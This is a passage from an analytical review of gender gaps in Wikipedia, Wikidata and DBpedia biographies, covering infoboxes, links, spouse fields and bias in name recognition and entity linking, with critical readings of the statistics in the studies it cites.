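Most of these differences follow from the design of the infoboxes. An athlete's infobox has rows for team and playing position but none for occupation, because the type of infobox already shows what the person does. Athletes were the largest professional group in the data, and 91% of them were men. "Title" also records an occupation, most often "Actor" or "Actress". Birth names mostly belong to artists who work under another name, though some may be the maiden names of married women.

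The spouse field is harder to explain this way. It appeared 4.4 times as often in women's infoboxes as in men's. Graells-Garrido and colleagues considered whether artists might marry notable people more often than athletes do, but the field was most common for people to whom DBpedia had assigned no profession. This weakens the explanation but does not rule it out, because the unassigned group could include many performers. The 2016 study by Wagner and colleagues found the field more often for women in both of the birth periods it examined.

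Only 12 of the 340 fields differed significantly, but this number understates the differences. Like the test for topics, these tests appear to treat percentages from hundreds of thousands of biographies as if they came from 100 people, so only very large gaps could reach significance.

Langrock and González-Bailón's study of edit-a-thons found that women's infoboxes were less comprehensive than men's, according to the Annenberg School for Communication. The artists and scientists in their data were also less likely than the comparison groups to have an infobox at all.

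### Links between articles

When the article on an architect mentions a colleague, it usually links to the colleague's article. Graells-Garrido and colleagues built a network of 4.2 million such links between about 700,000 biographies. Women were 15.6% of the people in the network, so if gender had no effect on linking, about 15.6% of links would lead to women. Instead, 37.8% of the links from women's articles led to women, compared with 9.95% of the links from men's articles.

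Articles about both genders linked to their own more than chance would predict, but not to the same degree. Women's articles linked to men's at 74% of the rate expected by chance, and men's articles linked to women's at 64%. Wagner and colleagues found the same asymmetry in all six languages in their 2015 study, most strongly in English and Russian. For one common case, they suggested that a husband's article should link to his wife's if hers links to his.

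The pattern also affects PageRank, a score that search engines have used to rank pages by the links they receive. Graells-Garrido and colleagues found that women were under-represented at the top of the ranking, and that their share reached its expected level only when the count included every biography in the network. The shortfall did not appear in artificial networks with shuffled links, where each article kept its number of incoming and outgoing links.

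Some of this must reflect real life. A male general in 1850 worked mostly with other men, so an accurate article about him would mention mostly men. The links matter for extraction because they show which articles mention which people. Methods that search one person's article for sentences about another person will find fewer sentences about women in men's articles. If only the wife's article mentions a marriage, a system can find it only there.

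### Events in careers and private lives

Sun and Peng (2021), in *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married*, studied which events Wikipedia editors describe and where in the article they put them. They collected data on 10,412 celebrities in eight occupations, from actors to chefs. They used Wikipedia's own headings to separate career from personal life, drawing on the 4,425 articles with a "Career" section and the 3,429 with a "Personal Life" section. For each occupation, they compared equal numbers of women and men.

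A model trained on news articles then marked the words that signal events, usually verbs such as "married" or "elected". To check it, volunteers marked the events in 10,508 sentences. About 93.5% of the events the model marked were correct, and it found 89.8% of the events in the text.

Sun and Peng ranked events by their odds ratio. If an event occurs m times among M events in men's sections and f times among F events in women's, the ratio is:

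OR = [m / (M − m)] / [f / (F − f)]

If "wedding" made up 20 of 10,000 events in men's career sections and 60 of 10,000 in women's, for example, the odds ratio would be 0.33. A value below 1 means the event is more typical of women.

A model that detected weddings more easily in sentences about women could produce such a result by itself. Sun and Peng therefore took sentences containing the 50 most skewed events and made 100 copies of each, half with women's names and half with men's, changing the pronouns to match. They ran the model on the copies and corrected the counts for the few events where its performance differed between the two halves by more than five percentage points.

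In the hand-checked sentences, however, the model found 87.1% of the events in women's career sections and 89.8% of those in men's, which suggests a small recall gap. Since swapping names made little difference, the cause could be how editors write the sentences. But one of these figures may be wrong, because the published recall for both groups combined is also 89.8%. It should be lower, since more than half the sentences are about women.

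Events from private life were among the five most typical of women's *career* sections in several occupations:

| Occupation | Most typical of women's career sections | Most typical of men's career sections |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | divorce, marriage, involve, organize, wedding | argue, election, protest, rise, shoot |
| Actors | divorce, wedding, guest, name, commit | support, arrest, war, sue, trial |
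| Comedians | birth, eliminate, wedding, relocate, partner | enjoy, hear, cause, buy, conceive |
| Dancers | married, marriage, depart, arrive, organize | drop, team, choreograph, explore, break |
| Chefs | hire, meet, debut, eliminate, sign | include, focus, explore, award, raise |

"Married" was also on the list for podcasters, but the lists for artists, chefs and musicians had no words about weddings, marriage or divorce. The actors Loretta Young and Grant Withers eloped in 1930, and their marriage was annulled a year later. Her article described this under "Career" and his under "Personal Life".

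Sun and Peng also report the reverse pattern for men, whose personal-life sections include professional events such as awards. This finding is less convincing because "award" was among the top events only for male dancers. Among chefs, birth and divorce were more typical of men's personal-life sections. Some groups were very small, and the career data included 30 male artists and 39 female musicians. The paper ranks the events without giving their odds ratios, so we cannot tell how large the differences were.

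This study improves on the word counts by comparing writers with writers and actors with actors. An ideal system would extract the same triple, (Loretta Young, spouse, Grant Withers), wherever the article mentions the marriage. But the placement could affect a system that reads only part of an article or uses the section heading as a clue.

### Profession, period and nationality

The main objection to most of these comparisons is that the women and men with articles differ in occupation and birth date. The women are more often actors, singers or recently born, while the men are more often footballers or soldiers. If articles about actors discuss marriage more than articles about footballers do, women's articles will mention it more often even when editors treat women and men in the same occupation alike.

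Differences in profession can create a large gap between men's and women's articles. Suppose 10% of athletes' articles and 40% of all others mention a spouse, regardless of gender. If 60% of the men and 20% of the women are athletes, 22% of the men's articles and 34% of the women's will mention a spouse. A researcher who ignored profession would report that women's articles mention spouses about one and a half times as often as men's.

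Nationality can be similarly misleading, especially when comparing languages. English articles about women might contain more family words than Spanish ones because English editors treat women differently, or because they write more about everyone's family. An earlier study by Hollink and colleagues of members of the European Parliament suggested that nationality and year of birth influenced its results more than gender did.

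Researchers can respond by splitting the data, as Wagner and colleagues did at 1900, or by adding profession and century to a regression. Either way, they must decide in advance which characteristics matter. A regression that includes "artist" as a profession, for example, will not separate opera singers from cartoonists.

### Comparing matched articles

Field, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, used matching, a method from studies where researchers cannot assign people to groups at random. For each woman, they searched for the man whose article was most similar in everything but gender, then compared the two. They judged similarity by Wikipedia's categories, the labels that editors put at the bottom of an article.

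The data, from March 2020, consisted of 444,045 English articles about living people, excluding very short articles and those marked as incomplete. The main comparison was between cisgender women and men, which in practice meant people whose gender Wikidata records simply as female or male. Transgender and non-binary people formed separate groups.

For example, if Marta Lindqvist, the invented engineer from the first section, is still alive, her categories are "Living people", "1931 births", "Swedish civil engineers" and "Bridge engineers". One candidate match is a Swedish footballer who was also born in 1931. Another is Karl Nyström, an invented Swedish bridge engineer born in 1934.

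The method gives rare categories more weight. A category's weight is usually the logarithm of the ratio of all articles to articles in that category. "Living people" contains every article in the data, so its weight is zero. If "1931 births" has 2,000 members, its weight is 5.4, while a category of 50 Swedish civil engineers gets 9.1, so Nyström is the better match.

A further adjustment deals with the length of the category lists. An article with 30 categories is likely to share some with almost anyone, so a method that only counted matches would favour long, well-developed articles. Dividing the weights by the number of categories overcorrects and favours short ones. Field and colleagues divided by a compromise between the article's own number of categories, n, and the average of 9.3:

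0.7 × 9.3 + 0.3 × n

The divisor is 9.5 for Nyström, who has ten categories, and 15.5 for a man with 30. The second man's weights are 1.6 times smaller than Nyström's, rather than three times smaller. This method did best overall among the six tested in trials on random groups of articles, where no real difference should appear.

If Lindqvist's article has 600 words and Nyström's has 700, the pair contributes a difference of 100 words to the average. If both articles also mention a marriage, hers will contain the word "husband" and his the word "wife". A comparison of vocabulary will then list "husband" as typical of articles about women and "wife" as typical of articles about men, even though the two articles say the same amount about marriage.

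Field and colleagues found good matches for 64,828 of the 108,915 women. Before matching, the words most typical of articles about men included "season", "League" and "club", and those most typical of articles about women included "actress". After matching, these words dropped from the top of the lists, leaving mostly pronouns, along with "women", "female" and "husband" for women and "himself" and "wife" for men.

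Matching removed much of the difference in sports vocabulary, which is consistent with the objection. The word list doesn't show whether the difference in family content remained. It still includes "husband", but it also includes "wife", and the example of Lindqvist and Nyström shows that such a pair of words can appear without any description gap. Counts of "divorced" or "children" in matched articles would be a better test. The paper gives figures on "Personal Life" sections only for non-binary people and transgender women. These sections, many of which discussed the person's gender identity, made up 8.5% and 7.3% of the text in their articles, compared with 2.7% and 1.9% in the matched men's articles.

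Other differences were clear after matching. Women's articles averaged 669 words, about 16% fewer than the 792 for men's. They were available in 5.4 languages on average, against 6.1 for men's. They also had fewer edits (126 against 147), but they were a year and a half newer on average. Dividing edits by age gives about 1.14 a month for both, so women's articles probably had fewer edits because they were newer, not because editors neglected them.

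The result on length contradicts the earlier studies. Graells-Garrido and colleagues had found women's articles very slightly longer than men's (6,013 characters against 5,955). Matching may explain the difference, but Field and colleagues also left out articles about dead people and the shortest articles, and Wikipedia had changed in the meantime. Matching alone can change such a result. In the same study, articles about African Americans were much longer than those about other Americans before matching (902 words against 711), but there was no significant difference afterwards.

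Averages for all women can also hide differences among them. Articles about African American women were available in 1.3 fewer languages than matched articles about American women whose categories did not mark them as belonging to a minority.

Matching excluded about 40% of the women because they had no good match, so the results may not apply to people with unusual careers. It also relies on the categories editors choose. If editors label a man "physicist" and a woman with the same work "science teacher", matching will compare her with male science teachers and miss the difference in labels. Field and colleagues did not compare infobox fields or links, so the older findings on both have yet to be checked with matching.

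### More recent evidence

After the 2015 studies, Wikipedia's editors began discussing guidance on writing about women, including a suggestion that husbands' articles should link back to their wives'. Some of the gaps from 2014 may have narrowed. At least one newer result contrasts with that of Field and colleagues. Bayer and Czarking0 report that American women biologists now have longer articles than men with the same h-index, and that editors revise the women's articles as often as the men's.

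In *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied the use of respectful and ordinary forms in Hindi and Bengali Wikipedia articles. Writers in both languages have to choose between the two when they refer to someone, a distinction that English grammar lacks. In Hindi, "she is a doctor" is "ve chikitsak hain" in the respectful form and "vaha chikitsak hai" in the ordinary one. Wikipedia has no guideline on which to use.

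Mukherjee and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o classify the first paragraphs of 10,000 Hindi and 10,000 Bengali articles. Their figures imply that the Hindi articles used the respectful form for about 82% of male subjects and 68% of female subjects. In Bengali, the shares were 88% and 85%. Nobel Peace Prize winner Malala Yousafzai received the respectful form in Bengali but not in Hindi.

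The Hindi gap is large, but the sample included gods, animals and fictional characters as well as real people, and the researchers did not control for profession. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 93% of a small Hindi sample and 85% of a Bengali one, so the three-point gap in Bengali could be partly measurement error. The Hindi result still suggests that some description gaps depend on the language and that studies of English alone would miss them.

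### Spouses, occupations and positions held

The differences that matter most for relation extraction are in facts that a knowledge base has a relation for, and spouses are the clearest case. By the 2014 percentages, infoboxes named a spouse for roughly 9,500 women and 11,800 men, even though men had more than five times as many biographies. A program that used these facts to label training sentences would therefore have almost as many examples about women as about men. If a model still did worse on women's marriages, having too few "spouse" examples about women would probably not be the reason.

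Those infoboxes held only a small part of Wikipedia's information about marriages. Only 2.4% of the biographies had a spouse field. The field sometimes linked to the spouse's own entry, sometimes gave only a name because the spouse had no article, and in some cases linked to the article on divorce. Extracting marriages from sentences could add many more, but it would also bring in any imbalance in those sentences. None of these studies measured the most useful figure, which is how often matched articles about women and men mention that the person is married.

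Women's biographies have an occupation field more often than men's, but this does not mean that Wikipedia records women's work more often. A footballer's occupation is obvious from the type of infobox, so a program that also used the infobox type would find occupations for many of the men who lack the field.

Zagovora, Flöck and Wagner (2017), in *(Weitergeleitet von Journalistin)*, examined 885 German Wikipedia articles about professions rather than individual people. When German had a male and a female title for a profession, usually only the male one had an article, and a reader who looked up "Journalistin" was redirected to "Journalist". On average, 83% of the professionals named in an article were men. Gendered titles also complicate linking job titles to these articles, because a system would have to treat "Journalistin" and "Journalist" as the same occupation.

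In the infobox data, "position" means a place on a sports team, such as goalkeeper, rather than a political or judicial office. Only about 2% of the people with that field were women. Women were 13% of the people DBpedia classed as office-holders and 9% of those it classed as politicians. "Elected" and "served" were among the three words most typical of men born before 1900, and "election" was among the events most typical of male writers' careers.

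These figures mainly reflect who held office. They do not show whether articles on women ministers list their posts as fully as articles on men who held the same ones. If they do, a system should extract the women's posts as easily as the men's, but it will have far fewer examples of women holding office.

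## Women and men in Wikidata and DBpedia

In Wikidata's first years, editors and bots reproduced Wikipedia's gender gap in biographies almost unchanged, without using any trained model. *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (2015) covered the 2.56 million people who then had a Wikidata record. Women were 15.6% of those with a stated gender, compared with 15.5% of English Wikipedia biographies in 2014.

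### How people get a record

Editors add Wikidata records for Wikipedia articles by hand or run reports and bots that create them, according to *WikiProject Women in Red/Metrics/Wikidata*, a page that the volunteers of Women in Red maintain. Writing an article does not automatically create a record. For a long time, editors added few records for people without articles. Klein, Gupta and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring the Gender Gap with Wikidata Human Gender Indicators*, found that 99.6% of the people in Wikidata in September 2014, and 98.1% in January 2016, had an article in at least one language. The exceptions included members of royal families whom editors had added to complete family trees. A woman without a Wikipedia article was therefore very unlikely to be in Wikidata.

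Imports from other databases have since loosened this tie. Saletti, Consonni and colleagues report in *DIVINWD* that Wikidata had more than 45 million records for scientific publications in December 2025. Many of the publications' authors have records too. In *Non-binary Gender Representation in Wikidata*, Metilli and Paolini say these imports are why "researcher" is one of the most common occupations in Wikidata.

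Every outside source also has a gender gap. In *Using Wikidata to Quantify the Gender Gap in Biographical Resources*, Martel and Villeneuve found that women were 14% of the people in 80 encyclopedias, biographical dictionaries and databases whose entries editors had matched to Wikidata records. Women's share was 3% in the directory of the United States Congress, 11% in the *Encyclopædia Britannica* and 27% in the *Dictionary of New Zealand Biography*. Martel and Villeneuve's 2026 update, *Cartographier le fossé des genres dans les ressources biographiques*, covers 101 works and puts women's share at 11.2%.

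Women's share would have fallen if Wikidata had grown mainly by copying such works, but women were about 28% of the people added between the 2015 study and December 2021, based on the counts Metilli and Paolini give for the later date. Most of the new records must therefore have come from other sources. The imported authors are an obvious candidate, though none of these studies breaks the growth down by source.

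Importing a complete list of people can also undo some of Wikipedia's selection. Hollink, van Aggelen and van Ossenbruggen (2018), in *Using the Web of Data to Study Gender Differences in Online Knowledge*, used Wikidata's records on 3,662 past and current members of the European Parliament. None of the 23 Wikipedia editions they examined covered all of them, and 13 covered a smaller percentage of the women than of the men. A database that lists every member has the same gender imbalance as the parliament itself, in this case 26% women.

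DBpedia depends more closely on Wikipedia than Wikidata does, since its rules turn articles and infoboxes into records and triples. It had about 3.16 million people in 2015, roughly 4% more than Wikidata, but Klein and colleagues found that the two databases had quite different facts about them. DBpedia gave a birthplace for 80% of people and a date of birth for 45%, compared with 31% and 72% in Wikidata.

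How records are selected can also change women's share. Yunus and colleagues gathered people from DBpedia's occupational classes, and 17.1% of them were women, although women's share of English Wikipedia biographies was close to 20% by then. DBpedia assigns these classes largely by infobox type, so the method probably favours athletes, whose articles usually have an infobox, over people whose articles have none.

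### What "sex or gender" records

All of these counts rely on one Wikidata relation, P21. Editors created it in February 2013 under the name "gender", with the permitted values male, female, intersex and unknown, but its labels in Italian, Portuguese and Czech meant "sex". In December 2013, after a long discussion, editors merged the two ideas and renamed the relation "sex or gender" in every language. A record therefore does not show whether "female" refers to sex assigned at birth or to gender identity.

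Bots filled in most of the values. Two days after P21 appeared, a user asked for permission to run a bot that would, for example, mark everyone in Wikipedia's category "Women physicists" as female. Metilli and Paolini identify at least seven bots that added genders in the first two years. Some used categories or library databases, while others guessed from first names or counted the pronouns in a person's article. A bot that treats Andrea as a woman's name, as it usually is in Germany, will mislabel most Italians named Andrea. Editors have corrected many such errors by hand, but Metilli and Paolini think a significant number remain, though they do not estimate how many.

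Editors' practice of adding genders to living people in bulk is still controversial. Centelles and Ferran-Ferrer (2024), in *Assessing knowledge organization systems from a gender perspective*, summarise complaints that it can misgender people and invade their privacy. Proposed remedies include requiring a reference for every gender value and limiting bulk edits to ten records at a time.

Changes to the way Wikidata groups gender values can alter a count without anyone editing a person's record. From 2014 to 2016, "transgender female" was not a subclass of "female", so a search for all women left out trans women. The omission matters a great deal to anyone counting trans people, but it hardly affects the overall biography gap, because only 1,125 records had that value in December 2021, compared with 1.8 million marked "female". Wikidata has even fewer records of non-binary people. Metilli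 and Paolini found 585 in April 2022, or about 8 per 100,000 records, compared with an estimated 360 per 100,000 people in the population.

Missing values are a bigger problem for the biography gap. The share of people in Wikidata with a stated gender fell from 96.5% in January 2016 to about 81% in June 2024. The missing values are not spread evenly. *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata* (2026) found a gender for 4,324 of 4,325 speakers, so the gaps are presumably concentrated among obscure people, such as researchers whose papers were imported. Saletti and colleagues guessed missing genders from authors' names, and warn that critics have found that their tool overcounts men.

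### Checking the latest count

*Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) reports the most recent figure. Women were 28.71% of the people with a stated gender in data downloaded on 6 August 2026. The paper's discussion gives 28.1%, apparently by mistake. Women's share of English Wikipedia biographies was 20.38% that summer, so on this count the gender gap is smaller in Wikidata.

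But the percentage is based on a total that looks too small. Kronk counts 6.51 million people, of whom 5.22 million have a stated gender. Metilli and Paolini had already found 7.57 million records marked male or female in December 2021. A query in UMBC's *Exploring Wikidata Through Queries*, a set of university course slides from 2022, returned 10.3 million people, though it may have counted some of them twice.

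The citizenship figures also indicate that the 2026 download was incomplete, unless editors have deleted a vast number of records. Kronk finds a citizenship on 2.49 million records. In 2019, Zhang and Terveen found more, 2.51 million, even though they counted only records that also had a gender, an occupation and a date of birth.

It also seems to have lost more men than women. The percentages in the paper work out to 1.50 million women and 3.72 million men, which is 18% fewer women and 35% fewer men than in December 2021. This would raise women's share. The paper does not compare its total with earlier ones, so it does not explain the difference.

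| Data from | Source | Women among all records | Women among records with a stated gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 or earlier | *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* | 13.9% | 15.6% |
| October 2019 | Zhang and Terveen | under 22% | not given |
| December 2021 | Metilli and Paolini | not given | 24.1% |
| June 2024 | Martel and Villeneuve | 20.9% | 25.7% |
| August 2026 | Kronk | 23.0% | 28.7% |

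Some of the percentages in the table are calculated from the sources' counts. If women's share of the records with a stated gender kept rising at its 2021 to 2024 pace, it was about 27% in August 2026. Kronk's figure is therefore probably one or two percentage points too high.

The choice of denominator matters about as much. Martel and Villeneuve divide by all records, which puts women's share of Wikidata at 20.9%, only a point above the English Wikipedia's 19.8% at the time. Nearly all English biographies have a stated gender, so this comparison probably makes Wikidata look more imbalanced than it is. But the records without a gender, a fifth of the total in Kronk's data, could be mostly men. Women's share would be 23.0% if all of those records were for men and 42.8% if all were for women. Neither extreme is plausible, but Kronk's tests reject the hypothesis that the missing values are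 a random sample.

### Professions and prizes

Zhang and Terveen tried to find out where Wikidata's gender gap comes from. Their data, from October 2019, covered 5.48 million people. To compare Wikidata with American employment statistics, they kept only United States citizens born since 1950 whose records included a gender and an occupation. This left 141,562 people, of whom 24.2% were women.

Sport greatly lowered women's share of the total. Men were more than 99% of the American football and baseball players, 87% of the basketball players and 86% of the association footballers. These four sports accounted for nearly 46% of all records for people born between 1986 and 1990. If women were about 5% of those athletes, they would have been between 33% and 42% of everyone else in that cohort. Actors were almost evenly split between men and women, but they made up less than 9% of the cohort.

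Zhang and Terveen treat the coverage of sport as a bias that editors introduce. They suggest that editors, who may be mostly men, write about what interests them. A 2021 survey cited by Metilli and Paolini found that 75% of Wikidata's editors were men and 16% were women. However, many of the athletes' records exist because Wikipedia had articles about them, so Wikipedia's editors, rather than Wikidata's, may have chosen whom to cover.

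To look within occupations, Zhang and Terveen needed categories that matched those of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Only seven of the 133 most common occupations matched one to one, and Zhang and Terveen chose the five academic ones: chemistry, computer science, economics, psychology and sociology. As an outside measure of notability, they also listed people in each field who had won awards from its main professional society since 1980.

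In all five fields, women's share of the Wikidata records was well below their share of the workforce. It was close to their share of the award-winners, with no significant difference in a paired t-test (p = 0.414). The paper concludes that within these professions Wikidata is "no more biased than the real world".

The test compares only five pairs of percentages, so it could easily have missed a moderate bias. Zhang and Terveen argue that it has enough power because the two sets of percentages are highly correlated (0.923). But with five pairs, a p-value of 0.414 implies a 95% confidence interval that runs from about four times the observed difference to about twice that difference in the opposite direction.

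A second check is more informative because it follows individuals. Zhang and Terveen searched Wikidata for each award-winner by name and found more than 90% of the economists but only about 40% of the chemists. The percentage with a record did not differ significantly between women and men in any of the five fields, and it was higher for women in four of them. Editors do not seem to have overlooked women who had won awards in their own profession.

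However, "the real world" here means the judgement of prize committees. If a committee overlooked women, a database that matched its choices would leave them out too. The comparison with the workforce has the opposite problem, because it includes many people early in their careers, who would rarely qualify for a record.

Reviews of the field have drawn broader conclusions than this evidence supports. In *Filling in the Blanks?*, Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 papers on gaps in Wikidata's content and found more on gender than on any other subject. They conclude that the gender gap seems to come from society or from Wikidata's sources, not from its editors' actions. They also describe records about women and men as similar in quality, citing Zhang and Terveen, who tested this only for American academics in five fields.

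Ripoll and colleagues rely on a study by Abián, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl to explain the origin of the gap. According to Centelles and Ferran-Ferrer, the study compared editing activity in Wikidata with Wikipedia page views and found no gender gap originating in Wikidata itself. Page views are a useful measure of what readers want, but a woman without an article attracts no views, so this baseline already includes Wikipedia's biography gap.

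### How much each record contains

Zhang and Terveen also compared the records themselves in the five academic fields. They used a tool from the Wikimedia Foundation that estimates the probability that a record deserves each grade from A to E. They combined the probabilities into a score:

4 × P(A) + 3 × P(B) + 2 × P(C) + 1 × P(D)

A record that was certain to deserve a C would score 2. The averages for women and men were almost the same, as were most of the other measures:

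| Average per record | Women | Men | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 2.11 | 2.13 | 0.418 |
| Statements | 18.35 | 19.74 | 0.010 |
| Names in different languages | 15.87 | 15.73 | 0.887 |
| Descriptions in different languages | 8.78 | 9.07 | 0.477 |
| Links to Wikipedia and its sister sites | 4.39 | 4.36 | 0.962 |

The exception is the number of statements, the facts that other programs take from Wikidata. Women's records had 7% fewer, so women would have about 18.3% of the statements in these fields, although they were 19.4% of the people. Age may explain the gap, because the comparison did not control for it and older scientists have usually had more jobs and prizes to record. Neglect is not an obvious explanation, since women's and men's records had nearly the same number of revisions (82 and 83) and of different editors (38 and 37).

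Hollink and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of properties recorded for women and men in the European Parliament, with a median of 20 for both. Among members who had given fewer than 100 speeches, the median was 19 for women and 20 for men, a small but statistically significant difference.

### Family facts in structured data

Articles about women mention family and relationships more often than articles about men do. A knowledge base might narrow this description gap, because it offers the same relations for everyone. It can also remove some differences in wording, since "husband" and "wife" both become "spouse". Wikidata's editors replaced "brother" and "sister" with "sibling" in 2017, but "mother" and "father" were still separate relations in March 2022.

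Hollink and colleagues compared the records of 969 women and 2,693 men who had sat in the European Parliament. They measured how typical each property was of each gender using pointwise mutual information (PMI), which other researchers had applied to words in articles. "Spouse", "father" and "number of children" were more typical of women, while "partner", "child", "sibling", "relative" and "mother" were among those more typical of men. Hollink and colleagues concluded that the women's records did not contain more family content overall.

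The two most common of these relations show opposite gaps:

| Relation | Women with it | Men with it |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 55 (5.7%) | 90 (3.3%) |
| Child | 18 (1.9%) | 154 (5.7%) |

Overall, the records contained 7.5 family facts per 100 women and 9.1 per 100 men, which supports the conclusion that women's records do not contain more family content as a whole. But the records named a spouse 1.7 times as often for women as for men, and an ordinary significance test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.001. The overall figures hide this gap, which is in the relation that studies of Wikipedia most often single out.

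Hollink and colleagues suggest that the gap for children arises because more of the men served decades ago, so their children have had time to become notable enough for a record. They attribute many of the other differences to nationality, since the properties typical of women included identifiers from Finnish, Swedish and Austrian databases, and those countries elected more women than average.

The spouse gap was larger in DBpedia, where the infobox data of Graells-Garrido and colleagues included the spouse field 4.4 times as often for women as for men. The lower ratio of 1.7 in Wikidata doesn't show that Wikidata's structure reduced the gap, because DBpedia's fields are structured too, and the DBpedia figure covers every profession while the Wikidata figure covers only politicians. A fair test would compare the same people in both databases, and none of these studies did so.

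A difference between men's and women's entries in DBpedia need not reflect how editors treat women. For example, among the same biographies, 45% of the men but only 25% of the women had a year of death. Women with articles are more often recent figures, so more of them are still alive.

Part of the spouse gap may follow directly from the biography gap. Suppose a knowledge base covers 200 women and 800 men, and 40 of the women are married to 40 of the men. If editors record each of these marriages on both partners' records, 20% of the women and 5% of the men will have a spouse listed. Women are then four times as likely as men to have a listed spouse because the database contains fewer women, even though the editors treated everyone alike.

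This could account for much of the ratio in DBpedia. The English Wikipedia had about 5.5 men for every woman in 2014, so if infoboxes named only spouses with articles, the ratio would be about 5.5, higher than the 4.4 in the data. But some infoboxes name a spouse who has no article, and Wagner and colleagues do not report how many. A study would have to count those spouses separately for women and men to find out whether editors take more interest in women's marriages.

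## Recognising names and linking them to people

Before software can extract a fact about someone from a sentence, it has to work out who the sentence is about. Suppose the article on Marta Lindqvist, the invented engineer, contains this passage: "Marta Lindqvist designed a footbridge with the architect Jonas Ek. She married him in 1958. Lindqvist later taught at a technical college."

Named entity recognition finds and labels the names. If the software mistakes "Lindqvist" in the last sentence for a company, it can't link the teaching post to a person and loses the fact.

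Coreference resolution groups the expressions that refer to the same person. Here it should link "She" and the later "Lindqvist" to "Marta Lindqvist", and "him" to "Jonas Ek". If the software leaves "She" unlinked, the marriage will be missing from the output. If the passage also mentioned a female colleague and the software linked "She" to her, the output would contain a false marriage instead of the true one.

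Entity linking then finds each person's record. If the linker picks the record of a skier who is also called Marta Lindqvist, the details of the engineer's footbridge, husband and teaching post are added to the skier's record. The engineer's record gains nothing, even if every other step worked perfectly. A language model that extracts triples from the passage may do all these steps at once, but it can still make the same mistakes.

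### Tests with first names

Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues (2019), in *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location*, tested name recognition with American baby names from 1880 to 2018. They call the names census data, but the file comes from the Social Security Administration. They put each name into nine templates, which included the name alone and sentences such as "Charlotte is a person" and "Charlotte is going to school". They ran the results through five free systems: Flair, CoreNLP, and the small, medium and large versions of spaCy.

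A system could fail by giving a name the wrong type or by not marking it at all. Mehrabi and colleagues counted these errors separately and together. They calculated each error rate first with every name counting equally, then with each name weighted by the number of babies who received it that year. The weighted rate is closer to the share of people affected, since missing "Charlotte" affects more people than missing a rare name.

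For the template "is a person", all five systems had higher weighted error rates for female names. The unweighted rates showed the same pattern, with four marginal exceptions. The paper plots the rates by year and gives no overall figure for the gap, but its list of Flair's most common mistakes gives some idea of the scale. Flair took the five most popular girls' names on the list for 2018 (Charlotte, Sofia, Victoria, Madison and Aurora) for places. Those names belonged to about 39,500 babies, compared with about 20,900 for the five most popular boys' names on the list.

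Newer versions were not reliably better. When spaCy's medium model went from version 2.0 to 2.1, its weighted error rate rose, on average twice as much for female names as for male names. CoreNLP 3.9 marked more names than version 3.8 but often gave them the wrong type. For example, it marked "June" as a date, while the older version had left it unmarked. CoreNLP's total number of errors did not change, so the paper's general claim that newer versions amplify gender bias is too strong.

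Mishra, He and Belli (2020), in *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, looked at ethnicity as well as gender. They chose 123 first names that they associated with Black, White, Hispanic and Muslim women and men, 15 or 16 for each of the eight groups. They put every combination of three names into templates such as "Alya told Jasmine that Andrew could pay with cash", producing 217 million sentences.

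They tested CoreNLP, two spaCy models, and three versions of a neural network that differed in how they represented words as numbers. The GloVe version used one fixed representation per word. The ConceptNet version used representations that their makers had adjusted to reduce gender and ethnic associations. The ELMo version built its representations from a word's letters and context. The table gives the percentage of names each system recognised as people, averaged over the groups from the paper's figures.

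| System | Women's names | Men's names | White names | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 91.1% | 90.0% | 96.9% | 88.4% |
| ConceptNet | 84.1% | 86.6% | 96.4% | 81.7% |
| ELMo | 86.2% | 89.8% | 90.9% | 87.1% |
| CoreNLP | 87.6% | 91.6% | 97.1% | 87.1% |
| spaCy, large | 87.9% | 83.8% | 94.2% | 83.1% |
| spaCy, small | 41.6% | 52.1% | 66.5% | 40.3% |

Four systems did better on men's names and two on women's. All six did better on White names, and for each system the racial gap was larger than the gender gap. CoreNLP recognised 97% of the White women's names but only 79% of the Black women's. The adjusted ConceptNet representations did not help, and the system using them did worst on Black women's names, at 70%.

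When Mishra and colleagues put the same names into 289 real news sentences, most of the systems again recognised White names best. But the name lists are short. In a group of 15, one name that a system never recognises lowers the average by nearly seven points, so the smaller gender gaps may depend on one or two names.

### Possible causes

Both studies point to the training data as a likely cause. Mehrabi and colleagues found that female names made up 62% of the different names in the baby-name records but only 42% of those that appeared in two standard training collections. Mishra and colleagues counted 323 mentions of the men's names on their list and 47 of the women's in one of these collections, a set of news stories from 1996. None of the Black women's names on the list appeared in it.

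These counts do not predict the results well, though. The GloVe system was trained on those news stories but did slightly better on women's names. It recognised 97% of the White women's names, which appear 17 times in the stories, but only 79% of the Hispanic men's, which appear 89 times. Its word representations came from a much larger body of text, so it could also learn from that text what a name looks like.

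Another cause is that some names are also places or ordinary words. "Charlotte" is a city in North Carolina, and "Santiago", one of the Hispanic men's names, is the capital of Chile. If parents name girls after places more often than they do boys, software that confuses people with cities will lose more facts about women, even if it has learned nothing about women. A simple check would be to remove names with a second meaning and see how much of the gender gap remains, but neither study did this.

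Kraft and Usbeck list both studies as evidence that automatic extraction can bias knowledge bases. But neither study built a knowledge base, and a recogniser is more likely to make mistakes on their templates than on a typical Wikipedia article. A biography usually gives the full name in its first sentence and the surname after that. A recogniser that gets "Charlotte" wrong on its own may get a full name right, and surnames in English seldom differ by gender.

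### Full names in longer texts

Some of the best tests with full names come from medicine, where hospitals must remove patients' names before sharing records. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tested nine tools on full names inserted into 100 templates, which were based on real hospital notes and averaged nearly 13,000 characters. The tools included newer models from spaCy and Flair and commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

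All nine tools found women's names at least as often as men's. The published figures imply gaps of less than three percentage points, and about half a point for spaCy and Flair. The comparison is flawed because the names Xiao and colleagues chose as rare for men, such as Nicki and Leslee, are mostly women's names, and their rare names for women include Glenn and Lyle. But this affects only two of the 16 sets of names.

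Names with a second meaning caused errors here too. The two full names that the tools missed most often both began with "An", which is both a Vietnamese first name and an English article. When Xiao and colleagues compared White, Black and Asian names that all had second meanings, most of the ethnic differences persisted. They did not repeat this comparison for gender.

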